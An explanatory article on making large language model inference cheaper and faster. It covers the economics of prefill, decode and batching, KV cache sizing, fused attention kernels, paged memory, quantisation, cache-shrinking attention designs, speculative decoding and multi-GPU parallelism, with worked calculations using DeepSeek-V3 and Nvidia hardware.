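# Inference optimisation for AI models: what the skill involves, how it is learned and how much of it is published

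## What happens when a language model answers a request, and what makes it expensive?

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, and inference optimisation is the engineering that makes this cheaper and faster without making the answers worse. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference on every request, so the bill grows with the number of users and the length of what they send and receive. Engineers used to leave optimisation until a model was finished. Gschwind's *AI: It's All About Inference Now* describes how developers now design parts of a model with its running cost in mind.

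Much of the skill is in working around an imbalance in the hardware. The chips that run these models can calculate far faster than they can fetch data from their own memory, and answering a request requires fetching a lot of data.

### From the prompt to the first token

Suppose a user pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary, and the whole prompt comes to 8,000 tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, and 8,000 of them make roughly 6,000 English words. The prompt goes to a serving engine, the software that schedules requests, manages memory and runs the model. (vLLM and SGLang are two popular open-source engines.) The engine splits the text into tokens, and each token becomes a long list of numbers that passes through the model layer by layer. In DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek whose weights anyone can download, the list has 7,168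 entries and there are 61 layers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Newer models have long since overtaken DeepSeek-V3, but it is a good model to use for calculations because DeepSeek published an unusual amount about how it runs.

A layer performs two steps. One is attention, which lets the model use information from earlier tokens while it processes the current one. For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a shorter list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the earlier tokens' keys and mixes those tokens' values, giving more weight to the tokens whose keys match best.

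A feed-forward network does the other job, passing each token separately through large matrices of weights (the model's trained parameters). Nearly all the layers of DeepSeek-V3 use a mixture of experts here. Each of these layers has 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only eight of them, plus one shared expert that processes every token. This lets the model have 671 billion parameters in total but use only 37 billion of them, called the active parameters, for any given token.

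An accelerator chip such as a GPU does all of this by running a sequence of kernels, which are programs that each perform one operation or several fused operations. A kernel typically reads weights and data from the chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), does arithmetic on them and writes the result back. Fusing operations reduces these reads and writes. For example, FlashAttention, a well-known fused kernel, never writes the large table of token-to-token scores to HBM.

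Since the user has supplied all 8,000 tokens in advance, the chips can process them in parallel through the layers. This phase, called prefill, ends with the first token of the answer, so it largely determines how long the user waits for the answer to start. Prefill also produces the keys and values of all 8,000 tokens, which the serving engine keeps in memory as the KV cache.

### Writing the answer

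To produce the rest of the answer, the model has to run once per token, in sequence, because each new token depends on the one before it. This stage is called decode. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) analysed prefill and decode separately for this reason, and the field has kept the distinction.

The KV cache saves the model from processing the contract again for every word of the summary. Each decode step computes a key and a value for only the new token and reads the others from memory. The drawback is that the cache takes up memory. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as about 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, 327 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B. For the 8,000-token contract, that makes 0.56 gigabytes in DeepSeek's model and 4.1 in Meta's. DeepSeek's figure is lower because its model stores one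 compressed list per token instead of separate keys and values for the many parallel parts of the attention step. The chips have to read the whole cache and the weights at every decode step.

How badly this suits the hardware depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations done per byte fetched from memory. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, which the chip designer Reiner Pope co-wrote, works this out for a single weight matrix. If each weight takes up two bytes and the chip processes B tokens together, it uses each weight in B multiplications and B additions, or about B calculations per byte. Google's TPU v5e, the textbook's example chip, can do about 240 calculations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Processing a prompt of more than about 240 tokens is therefore compute-bound, meaning that the speed of calculation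 is the limit. Decoding a single request is memory-bound, meaning that the speed of fetching data from memory is the limit, because the chip processes one token at a time. It does only about one calculation per byte, and its arithmetic units sit idle for more than 99 per cent of the time.

The remedy is to process requests from many users together, in a batch, so that the machine reads the weights once for all of them. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to a single trip to a warehouse that fills many orders. Batching doesn't help with attention, because each request has its own KV cache and a bigger batch means more caches to read. By the textbook's derivation, attention does about T/2 calculations per byte during prefill for a prompt of T tokens, which is plenty, but only about one per byte during decode, whatever the batch size.

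Measurements support this. In 2023 *SARATHI* timed a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on an Nvidia A6000 and found that a token took 200 times as long in decode as in prefill when the chip served one request, 100 times as long with two requests and 16.7 times as long with eighteen. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026), which covers batches of 100 to 2,000 requests, found the same split on newer workloads, except that with an 8-billion-parameter model and small batches, prefill was not compute-bound either. It also found that reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer, spend a larger share of their time in decode, so the inefficient phase has been growing.

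### A two-part estimate

Pope turned all this into an estimate simple enough for a blackboard, in a lecture that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel filmed in 2026. Pope used to work on Google's TPU chips and now runs MatX, a chip start-up in which Patel has invested. His idea is that one step of decode cannot be quicker than the calculation it requires, nor quicker than the memory reads it requires:

> Compute time ≥ (2 × batch × active parameters) ÷ (chip's calculations per second)

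> Memory time ≥ (bytes of weights + batch × context length × KV bytes per token) ÷ (memory bandwidth)

The 2 is there because each parameter requires a multiplication and an addition. (On the blackboard, Pope left it out and counted the pair as one operation.) Context length is the number of tokens the model has read and written so far in that conversation. The chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so a step takes at least as long as the slower of the two.

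Only some of these terms grow with the batch. The time to read the weights stays fixed, while the time to calculate rises with every request. At some batch size the two are equal, and beyond that point there is little left to gain from sharing the weights among more users. Ignoring the KV cache for the moment, set the calculation equal to the weight reading and solve:

> Batch = (calculations per second ÷ memory bandwidth) × (bytes per parameter ÷ 2) × (total parameters ÷ active parameters)

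The last factor comes from using a mixture of experts. Each expert processes only a fraction of the batch, so keeping every expert busy takes a bigger batch.

One example of the hardware is NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 GPUs that work closely together. NVIDIA lists its memory at 20 terabytes and its bandwidth at up to 576 terabytes per second. Its peak speed with 4-bit numbers is 1,080 quadrillion calculations per second, according to the "dense" figure in NVIDIA's specifications. The specifications also give a higher figure, but it holds only when many of the numbers are zero. Dividing the dense figure by the bandwidth gives 1,875 calculations per byte fetched. With 4-bit weights each parameter takes half a byte, so the middle factor is a quarter, and multiplying the two gives about 470. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with roughly 700 billion parameters and 37 billion of them active,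 contributes a factor of 19, which brings the batch to about 8,900 requests. At that size, reading the 350 gigabytes of weights and doing the calculations each take 0.61 milliseconds.

Pope's answer in the lecture was lower, about 2,400. He used a hardware figure of 300 instead of 470, which fits the previous generation of chips, and he told Patel that DeepSeek activates 32 of its 256 experts, a factor of 8. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model activates eight routed experts and one shared one, and the factor of 19 comes from the report's parameter counts. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, gives a similar batch size. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* puts its bandwidth at 22 terabytes per second per GPU. The batch comes to about 7,500 with the 4-bit speed Nvidia quotes for training, and 10,700 with the higher one it quotes for inference.

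DeepSeek's report suggests that batches of this order of magnitude are realistic. It describes a minimum decode installation of 320 GPUs in which each expert usually handles no more than 256 tokens per step. Since each token uses eight of the 256 experts, that corresponds to a batch of at most about 8,200 across the whole installation. Even then, DeepSeek found that the bottleneck was memory access, not calculation. The hardware was older, so the close match with 8,900 is partly luck.

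### What sharing is worth

The table applies Pope's estimate to the same model and cabinet, this time including the KV cache. It assumes that every user is 8,000 tokens into a conversation and that the cache takes 70 kilobytes per token. The last column shows the machine time each token uses, in millionths of a second. Cost is proportional to this time.

| Requests in batch | Reading weights (ms) | Reading KV caches (ms) | Calculating (ms) | Whole step (ms) | Tokens per second for each user | Machine time per token (µs) |
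|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.001 | 0.00007 | 0.61 | 1,640 | 609 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.71 | 1,420 | 7.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 1.58 | 630 | 1.58 |
| 8,900 | 0.61 | 8.7 | 0.61 | 9.3 | 110 | 1.04 |

No real system reaches these theoretical limits, but the proportions are informative. Reading the KV caches takes longer than the calculation at every batch size, and on these assumptions that is true for any conversation longer than about 560 tokens. This is why engineers put so much effort into shrinking the cache or reading less of it, as sparse attention does.

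Pope told Patel that serving users without batching can make the economics a thousand times worse. The top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of about 580, and the formula gives a factor of about 8,900 for very short conversations, where the caches hardly matter. A thousand is therefore a fair round number for what the estimate implies.

That figure is probably too high for a mixture of experts, because the formula assumes that a lone user's request reads all 700 billion parameters, when the machine need only fetch the experts that the router picked. Zhao and colleagues describe this as an advantage of such models for personal use, and report that a server costing about $10,000, with a consumer GPU, can run the full DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second. Counting only the 37 billion active parameters reduces the gap to about 30 for the 8,000-token conversation and about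 470 for a very short one. This reduction disappears quickly as users join: if requests spread evenly over the experts, a batch of 64 already uses 87 per cent of them. SARATHI's 200-fold difference between single-request decode and prefill is the closest figure here to a measured value, though it is for a model without experts. "Up to a thousand" is best read as the top of a range that starts in the tens.

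Large providers can fill batches more easily because they have more traffic, but this advantage is not overwhelming. Pope estimated that a batch of 2,000 running about 64 steps per second produces 128,000 tokens per second, perhaps a thousandth of the worldwide traffic he remembered Google announcing for its Gemini models. Requests don't wait long either, because in his account the machine starts a new batch every 20 milliseconds, whether or not it is full. A request therefore waits at most 20 milliseconds to join a batch and another 20 for the step to finish.

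### Why faster output costs more

Some providers sell a fast mode. Patel gave the going rate as six times the price for 2.5 times the speed, and asked Pope what the customer is paying for. Pope said it was mostly a smaller batch. In the table, a provider that cuts the batch from 1,000 to 100 makes each user's output 2.2 times faster and multiplies the machine time per token by 4.5. That is surprisingly close to the commercial terms for such a crude model, but it doesn't prove that providers do exactly this. They don't publish their batch sizes, and Pope mentioned that speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, could also contribute.

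A customer who paid a hundred times more could not get a hundred times the speed on the same machine. Shrinking the batch below 100 requests barely speeds up generation, because every step still has to read the weights, which takes 0.61 milliseconds. A cheap slow mode would also be disappointing. Raising the batch from 1,000 requests to 8,900 cuts the cost per token by about a third, but each user waits six times as long for every word. Reading the weights is by then a small part of the cost, and the rest comes from the calculation and the private KV caches, which requests can't share.

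The gap between prefill and decode shows up in prices too. Pope recalled output tokens costing three to five times as much as input tokens, which is what one would expect if prefill spreads each reading of the weights over thousands of tokens and decode over far fewer. (Outsiders can run this reasoning backwards and infer something about a lab's design from its price list.)

### What the estimate leaves out

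The two formulas account for memory speed but not memory capacity. In the example, 8,900 caches of 0.56 gigabytes fill 5 of the cabinet's 20 terabytes. If every user had a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the caches would need about 62 terabytes, and the provider would have to reduce the batch to roughly 2,800. Smaller machines reach the limit much sooner. *AlignedServe* (2026) notes that a batch of hundreds of requests usually needs more memory than GPUs have. *How To Scale Your Model* works through the case of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on eight TPUs, with 8,192 tokens per request. Memory runs out at around 16 requests, with a theoretical output of about 790 tokens per second. With a cache one-fifth the size, 64 requests fit and the theoretical output rises to about 3,760 tokens per second.

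The table also leaves out the network. Experts sit on different chips, so each layer has to send tokens out and collect the results. Zhao and colleagues calculated how long these transfers alone would take for DeepSeek-V3. Over a common data-centre network, with 32 tokens per chip at a time, they take 14.76 milliseconds per step across the 61 layers, which caps output at 67 tokens per second for each user however fast the chips are. With the much faster links inside one of Nvidia's 72-GPU cabinets, the cap rises to about 1,200, though they stress that nobody has tested the higher figure. Even in theory, a cap of 1,200 puts the top two rows of the table out of reach.

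Pope also left out the arithmetic of attention, which he considers small next to the memory traffic. This is doubtful for DeepSeek-V3, since its compressed cache reduces reading but requires more calculation, and Zhao and colleagues write that the attention computation typically dominates the running time with long contexts. Pope also assumes that fetching and calculating overlap perfectly. The textbook is more cautious than the lecture and adds the time for reading the caches to the larger of the other two terms. According to the textbook, compilers often fail to achieve even that much overlap. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* splits each pass through the model into four kinds of delay, with explicit assumptions about which of them can overlap. It then searches the possible ways of dividing a model among GPUs for the fastest one at a given cost. One would want something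 like that for a real purchase, but the blackboard version is mostly enough to see which term dominates.

Inference engineers trade off four quantities: latency, throughput, cost and quality. Latency is how long a user waits, both for the first token and for each one after it. Throughput is how many tokens the machine produces per second for all users, and cost is the money spent on each token. A larger batch raises throughput and lowers cost, but increases latency. The effect on quality is harder to calculate. Storing weights in fewer bits or activating fewer experts lowers the cost in every row of the table, but may also make the answers worse. When Patel asked how much quality a model loses as its designers activate a smaller share of it, Pope said that analysis could not settle the question and looked up an experiment instead.

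## How do engineers make the same model cheaper and faster to run?

Engineers can change the software around a model, which in principle doesn't affect its answers, or change how the model stores and computes things, which may affect them. Both kinds of technique work mostly by reducing memory traffic. Several of the original papers date from 2022 and 2023. Their methods are now standard, but they were tested on old chips and compared with old alternatives, so newer figures better show what an engineer can gain today.

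### Fused attention kernels

In *Inference Engineering*, Kiely (2026) gives a toy example of what fusing kernels saves. One kernel doubles every number in a list, and another triples the results. A single kernel that multiplies every number by six does the same job with one fewer write and one fewer read.

The waste is much bigger in attention. In a plain implementation, one kernel compares every query with every key and writes the scores to HBM. Another reads the scores, turns each row into weights that add up to one (softmax) and writes those back. A third reads the weights and uses them to average the values. With an 8,000-token prompt, the scores and the weights each form a table of 64 million entries. A large model can need more than a hundred of these tables per layer, because attention consists of many heads that run in parallel, each with its own queries.

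Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) described in *FlashAttention* how a kernel can do without these tables. It loads a block of keys and values into a small on-chip memory, which on Nvidia's A100 was about ten times as fast as HBM. It computes the scores for that block there, uses them and discards them. But softmax needs the total of a whole row, and the kernel has only part of the row at a time.

The kernel solves this by keeping a running total and correcting it when a larger score appears. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, after subtracting the largest score to keep the numbers small. Suppose a row has the scores 1, 3, 2 and 5, and the kernel reads them two at a time. After the first pair, the largest score is 3 and the total is e^(−2) + e^0, or 1.135. The second pair contains a 5, so the kernel multiplies the old total by e^(3−5) to get 0.154, then adds e^(−3) + e^0. The new total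 is about 1.20, the same as if all four scores had been processed at once. The kernel also multiplies the partial weighted sum of the values by e^(3−5) before adding the second pair's values.

On an A100, with a GPT-2 model and 1,024 tokens, this reduced memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The amount of arithmetic actually went up by 13 per cent. (These figures include the backward pass, which only training needs.)

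By 2026 the bottleneck had moved, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply matrices about twice as fast as the previous generation, Hopper, but the unit that computes exponentials for softmax is no faster on the B200. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculated that for one typical block a B200 needs 2,048 clock cycles for the matrix multiplications and 2,048 more for the exponentials. On Hopper the multiplications would have taken twice as long, leaving time to compute the exponentials alongside them. The new kernel computes the softmax of one block while it multiplies the matrices of another, and it shifts some exponentials to the ordinary arithmetic units, which approximate them with a polynomial. It reaches up to 71 per cent of the chip's peak speed and is up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of Nvidia's own library, cuDNN.

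The remaining gains are smaller and less even. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average improvement of 7.3 per cent over FlashAttention-4. But its kernel was 1.5 per cent slower in the forward pass when each token attends only to earlier ones, as happens when a language model runs prefill.

FlashAttention gives the same result as ordinary attention, apart from rounding, but takes much more work to write and maintain. Kiely writes that ordinary attention fits in a few dozen lines of code while FlashAttention takes tens of thousands, and that moving handwritten kernels to each new generation of chips takes substantial work. FlashAttention helps mostly in prefill and training. In decode, each request has only one new row of scores per head, so there is no big table to avoid, and the time goes into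 reading the KV cache.

### Keeping the batch full

Early serving systems ran each batch until every answer in it was complete. A request that needed only a one-word answer left its slot empty until the longest answer in the batch was finished. *GAUSS* (2026) credits a system called Orca with the solution, continuous batching, in which finished requests leave the batch after every decode step and waiting requests take their places.

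*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the vLLM engine, and its results allow a rough estimate of how much continuous batching increases throughput. On A100 chips, vLLM handled up to 22 times as many requests per second as FasterTransformer, an Nvidia engine that lacked continuous batching. It handled at most 8 times as many as a reconstruction of Orca that had continuous batching but wasted memory in the same way as FasterTransformer. Where the gap was 22-fold, continuous batching alone must therefore account for a factor of at least 2.7 (22 divided by 8).

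In a newer measurement, filling the batch cut the energy per token by more than two-thirds. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) ran vLLM on Blackwell hardware and raised the traffic from one request per second to sixteen. Output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens per second, while the GPU's power draw rose only from 662 to 802 watts.

Larger batches make users wait longer. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) reports a widely cited measurement by the company Databricks, in which larger batches gave 14 times the throughput and 4 times the latency on a model with 7 billion parameters. The trade-off gets worse as the batch grows. *SLIM* (2026) tested four older models and found that throughput levelled off well before the GPU ran out of memory, while latency kept rising roughly in line with batch size. Admitting requests until memory is full may therefore add delay without increasing throughput.

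Memory still often limits the batch size, and engines used to waste much of it. Nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, so an engine would reserve one unbroken block of memory big enough for the longest answer allowed. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20 to 38 per cent of the cache memory in such systems held actual keys and values.

PagedAttention manages the key-value cache much as an operating system manages memory. The engine divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and gives a request another block only when its last one is full, so a sequence wastes at most 15 token slots. A table records where the blocks are, so they can lie anywhere in memory. In 2023 this gave two to four times the throughput of FasterTransformer and Orca at the same latency. The advantage was smaller for a 175-billion-parameter model with short requests, because that set-up had enough memory and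 was limited by computation instead.

The kernel has to look up every block, which made the attention step 20 to 26 per cent slower than FasterTransformer's. Engineers also have to write attention kernels that can read the table. *vAttention* (2024) avoids this by using the GPU's own virtual memory, which lets the kernel address separate pieces of physical memory as one continuous stretch. Because the engine no longer reserves space for whole answers, it can run out of memory partway through one. It then has to evict a request and later recompute its cache or copy it back from the computer's main memory.

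Paging also made it easy for requests to share parts of the cache. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, which the engine would otherwise process again for every request. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same opening produce the same cache for it. With prefix caching, the engine keeps one copy and points both requests to it. If a user asks a second question about the 8,000-token contract, the engine only has to process what comes after the cached part.

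Kwon and colleagues tested prefix sharing on English–German translation with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. Throughput was 1.67 times that of an idealised Orca when requests shared 80 tokens of instructions, and 3.58 times when they shared 341. Part of each gain comes from paging itself, so the rise from 1.67 to 3.58 better indicates the benefit of sharing than either number alone. Prompts must match from the first token, so if an application puts the current date and time at the top, everything after it misses the cache. Stored prefixes also take up memory that live requests could use, which is why the team did not keep caches between conversation turns in its chatbot test.

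### Fewer bits per number

Developers commonly train and release models with 16-bit weights, which is more precision than inference usually needs. Quantisation stores these weights in 8 or 4 bits, so each read from memory brings in two or four times as many. It also speeds up the arithmetic on recent chips.

Suppose an engineer wants to store the weights 0.12, −0.33, 0.70 and 0.04 as 4-bit integers, which can represent whole numbers from −7 to 7. Dividing by a scale of 0.1 and rounding gives 1, −3, 7 and 0. The model stores these integers and the scale, and the kernel later multiplies them to recover 0.1, −0.3, 0.7 and 0. The largest weight determines the scale, so a single outlier makes the rounding coarser for every other weight in its group. Gschwind describes methods that limit this problem by giving each small group of weights its own scale. AWQ, a popular method, also identifies the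 weights that are multiplied by the largest inputs when the model runs, and protects them from rounding error.

The weights don't change during inference, so engineers can compute their scales in advance. The KV cache and the intermediate results depend on the user's text, so Gschwind favours computing their scales as the model runs. If simple rounding lowers a model's quality too much, the developer can simulate the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it.

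Storing weights at 4 bits can let a model run on a machine that could not otherwise hold it. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 35 at 4 bits. *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) ran a model of that class on one 48-gigabyte card for 24 hours, with ten requests at a time. The card produced 109 tokens per second in total, and each request received 11 to 15 tokens per second while generating. The result depended on Marlin, a kernel that multiplies 16-bit inputs by 4-bit weights. The paper counts the same compressed file run without such a kernel as a different deployment, so these speeds may not apply to it.

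Quantising the cache makes room for more requests. *Inference Optimization of Foundation Models on AI Accelerators* (2024) reports that vLLM's first version of an 8-bit cache raised throughput by 49 per cent on an A100 but reduced accuracy on a set of Python programming problems by up to 2.4 per cent. That loss is small for a chatbot, but perhaps not for a coding agent that has to get dozens of steps right in a row. Quantisation generally reduces quality, so an engineer has to measure the loss on the tasks the customer cares about.

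### Smaller caches by design

A model's designers can also make the cache smaller from the start. Its size per token is

> Bytes per token = 2 × layers × sets of keys and values per layer × numbers per key × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. In the original design every attention head has its own set. LLaMA-3.1 405B has 126 layers and 128 heads, and each key is a list of 128 numbers at 2 bytes each, so the original design would need 8.3 megabytes per token, or 66 gigabytes for the contract.

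Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set of keys and values, while each head keeps its own queries. In LLaMA-3.1 405B, 16 heads share each set, which leaves 8 sets per layer and reduces the cache to the 516 kilobytes per token that Zhao and colleagues report. Multi-query attention goes further and uses one set for all the heads, but Gschwind notes that grouping preserves more of the model's expressiveness.

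The compressed list that DeepSeek-V3 stores for each token comes from a different method, multi-head latent attention. Each layer multiplies the token's 7,168 numbers by a matrix that reduces them to 512, and stores those with 64 numbers that carry the token's position. Further matrices can rebuild separate keys and values for all 128 heads, but the software combines these matrices with the calculations on either side, so it never writes out the full-sized keys and values. The 576 stored numbers, at 2 bytes each in 61 layers, account for the 70 kilobytes per token. Storing separate keys and values, each with 128 numbers per head, would take 4 megabytes per token. A thousand users with 8,000-token conversations would then need 32 terabytes, more than the 20 terabytes in the 72-GPU cabinet.

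These savings add to those of a good kernel. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that FlashAttention helps more when there are fewer keys and values to move. But designers normally have to choose the scheme before training, when its effect on quality is difficult to predict. Latent attention also takes more calculation, and Kiely says it is hard to export to TensorRT, an Nvidia tool for compiling models.

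### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle during decode. A small, fast draft model first writes, say, five tokens. The large model then processes all five in a single step, as if they were a short prompt, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each of them. The system keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails this check, replaces that one and discards the rest. If all five pass, the system gets a sixth token from the same step, because the large model has already calculated what should come next.

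Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, devised a check that doesn't alter the large model's behaviour. The system always accepts a token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's figure divided by the draft model's. Suppose the draft model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 60 per cent and the large model gives it 45 per cent. The system accepts "Tuesday" three times out of four when the draft model proposes it, so the word appears 45 per cent of the time, as it would with the large model alone. After a rejection, the system picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model did.

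If each drafted token passes with probability a and there are d of them, the expected output of one step is

> 1 + a + a² + … + a^d = (1 − a^(d+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

Each step produces at least one token. It produces a second if the first draft token passes, a third if the first two pass, and so on. If each draft token has an 80 per cent chance of passing (a = 0.8) and the draft model proposes five (d = 5), a step produces 3.69 tokens on average. Drafting also takes time. If one run of the draft model takes 5 per cent as long as a run of the large one, five runs make the step a quarter longer, and the speed-up falls to 2.95 times. Leviathan and colleagues measured a speed-up of two to three times on an 11-billion-parameter model.

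The large model has to process six positions to produce those 3.69 tokens, so each token takes 1.63 times as much calculation as before. The extra calculation adds no time when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but a big batch already keeps them busy. The table shows the effect for the DeepSeek-sized model on the 72-GPU cabinet, assuming conversations short enough that the KV caches hardly matter and ignoring the draft model.

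| Requests in batch | Ordinary step (ms) | Step checking six positions (ms) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 3.7 |
| 3,000 | 0.61 | 1.23 | 1.8 |
| 5,500 | 0.61 | 2.26 | 1.0 |
| 8,900 | 0.61 | 3.66 | 0.6 |

Up to about 1,500 requests, the machine finishes the extra calculation before it has finished reading the weights. At 8,900 it has no time to spare, and speculation makes it slower. (The top row is too generous for a mixture of experts, because six tokens from a lone user call on more experts than one token does.)

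Smaller machines reach the limit much earlier. On an H100, a Hopper chip, an ordinary model with 16-bit weights spends equal time reading weights and calculating at a batch of about 300. Checking four positions at a time therefore uses up the spare computing capacity at a batch of about 75. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, measured this in vLLM on an H100. They used EAGLE, which replaces the draft model with a small network attached to the large one, to draft three tokens at a time for Llama 3.1 8B. On school maths problems, the speed-up fell from 1.73 times at a batch of one to 1.21 times at a batch of 128.

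*AgentSpec* (2026) reports a worse result for coding agents using another 8-billion-parameter model. A newer version of EAGLE was more than 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding for a single request, but slower than ordinary decoding when the maximum batch size exceeded 32. *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025) states that, in general, the gain from speculation is limited by how much computing capacity the machine would otherwise have wasted.

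The speed-up doesn't always shrink as batches grow. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) found that it fell with batch size for Llama 4 Maverick, which has roughly 400 billion parameters, but rose for Llama 3.1 8B. Long conversations are one reason to expect exceptions, because reading the KV caches then takes up most of a step. In the 8,900-request example with 8,000-token conversations, a step takes 9.3 milliseconds, and checking six positions needs only 3.66 milliseconds of calculation outside attention. Speculation could then still make the model faster, as long as calculation speed doesn't become the limit on attention, which is less certain with DeepSeek's compressed cache.

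Batch size depends on how fast requests arrive and how long each one stays, and speculation changes how long they stay, so an operator can't simply choose a batch size and look up the speed-up. In *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, Kong (2026) builds this into a model of vLLM's latency and uses it to explain why speed-ups often fade as traffic increases. Epoch AI's economic model, which assumes 80 per cent acceptance and a fixed cost per token, gives 66 per cent more throughput for Llama 3 70B and twice as much for the 405-billion-parameter version, both well short of a factor of 3.69.

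Researchers are still finding improvements. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) has the draft model prepare its next guesses while the large model checks the previous ones. This averages almost five times the speed of ordinary decoding and is 30 per cent faster than the best other speculative methods. However, the gains are again largest at small batches, and the drafting takes extra GPUs.

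Speculative decoding guarantees exactly the same output only in theory. Liu and colleagues found that answers sometimes differed when it was switched on, even with random sampling switched off. Answers also differed between batch sizes without speculative decoding, so the researchers attribute the differences to rounding and the order in which a GPU adds numbers, not to the method.

### Dividing the work among chips

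Splitting a model across GPUs makes it faster as well as helping it fit in memory. The 4-bit weights of the DeepSeek-sized model take 350 gigabytes, and one GPU in the GB300 cabinet has about 280 gigabytes of memory. Even if the weights fitted, one GPU would need 44 milliseconds to read them, while 72 GPUs reading their own shares in parallel need 0.61 milliseconds.

Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across the chips, which all work on the same token at once and then add up their partial results, typically twice per layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers. This requires much less communication, but a single answer gets no faster because each token has to pass through the chips in turn. Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across the chips.

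All of this adds communication time. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) treats the time per token as calculation time plus communication time, both of which grow with the batch. The network can easily matter more than the chips, as in the ceilings Zhao and colleagues calculated for DeepSeek-V3. Uneven splits also waste memory. *ShuntServe* (2026), a system for pipelines of mismatched rented GPUs, has to limit the batch to what the stage with the least free memory can hold, even if the other stages have room.

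Engineers can also separate prefill from decode, because a long prefill on a shared machine holds up everyone who is in the middle of an answer. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights on four H100s, reading the weights for one decode step takes about 10 milliseconds, so users could see a new token roughly that often. Processing a 100,000-token prompt takes at least 3.5 seconds at the chips' peak speed, and everyone else's text stops until it is finished.

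One remedy is to cut the prompt into chunks and process one chunk alongside each decode step, which makes the output arrive more steadily but lowers throughput somewhat. The other is to run prefill and decode on separate machines. The prefill machines process the prompt and send the KV cache over the network to the decode machines, which generate the answer. Each group can then have the number of machines and the batch size that suit it. *ShuntServe* explains that these differ because adding prompts to a batch lengthens prefill proportionally, while adding requests to a decode batch barely lengthens the step. DeepSeek's smallest prefill unit for DeepSeek-V3 has 32 GPUs, and its smallest decode unit has 320.

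Using separate machines for prefill and decode means transferring the cache between them, and it makes capacity harder to plan. Over a 400-gigabit link, the contract's cache takes about 11 milliseconds to move with DeepSeek-V3 and 83 with LLaMA-3.1 405B, so a compact cache helps here as well. If customers switch from long prompts with short answers to short prompts with long answers, the prefill machines sit idle while the decode machines are overloaded.

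### Combining the techniques

According to Kiely, the three main engines (vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM) all come with continuous batching and support quantisation, speculative decoding, prefix caching, parallelism and separate prefill. Engineers who use them spend their time testing combinations of these techniques, and they can't predict the result by multiplying the published gains together.

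The B200 chip multiplies 4-bit numbers up to four times as fast as 16-bit ones, but *Attn-QAT* (2026) found that 4-bit attention does not speed up by the same factor. The exponentials in the softmax already take as long as the multiplications on this chip, and converting the softmax weights to 4 bits adds work to that stage. The paper's kernel therefore uses 4 bits to compare queries with keys but 8 bits to mix the values.

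*Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (Liu and Li, 2026) describes a more intricate form of speculation. Ordinary speculation drafts a single chain of tokens, so one early mistake wastes everything after it. Tree-structured speculation keeps alternatives where the draft model is unsure. It might draft both "the" and "a", continue each, and have the large model check all the branches in one step.

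This is fairly easy with an ordinary KV cache. Each token has its own entry, so the engine only has to stop tokens on one branch from attending to tokens on another. But DeepSeek-V4 merges the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one compressed entry. Two branches that split in the middle of such a group produce different compressed entries. If the engine stored one from a branch that later failed the check, the rejected text would influence the rest of the answer.

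Liu and Li's version compresses each branch separately and holds the results in a temporary area. After the large model chooses a path, the engine copies that path's entries into the permanent cache and drops the others. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight GPUs, they compared it with single-chain speculation, with the large model checking the same number of tokens in both.

Lengthening the single chain barely helped. On maths problems, it yielded 2.84 accepted tokens per step whether the draft model proposed four tokens or seven. If every guess had the same 0.71 probability of acceptance, the formula would predict a rise from 2.8 to 3.2, so the draft model's later guesses must be much worse than its early ones. Trees yielded up to 3.15 accepted tokens per step when the large model checked five tokens and 3.41 when it checked eight.

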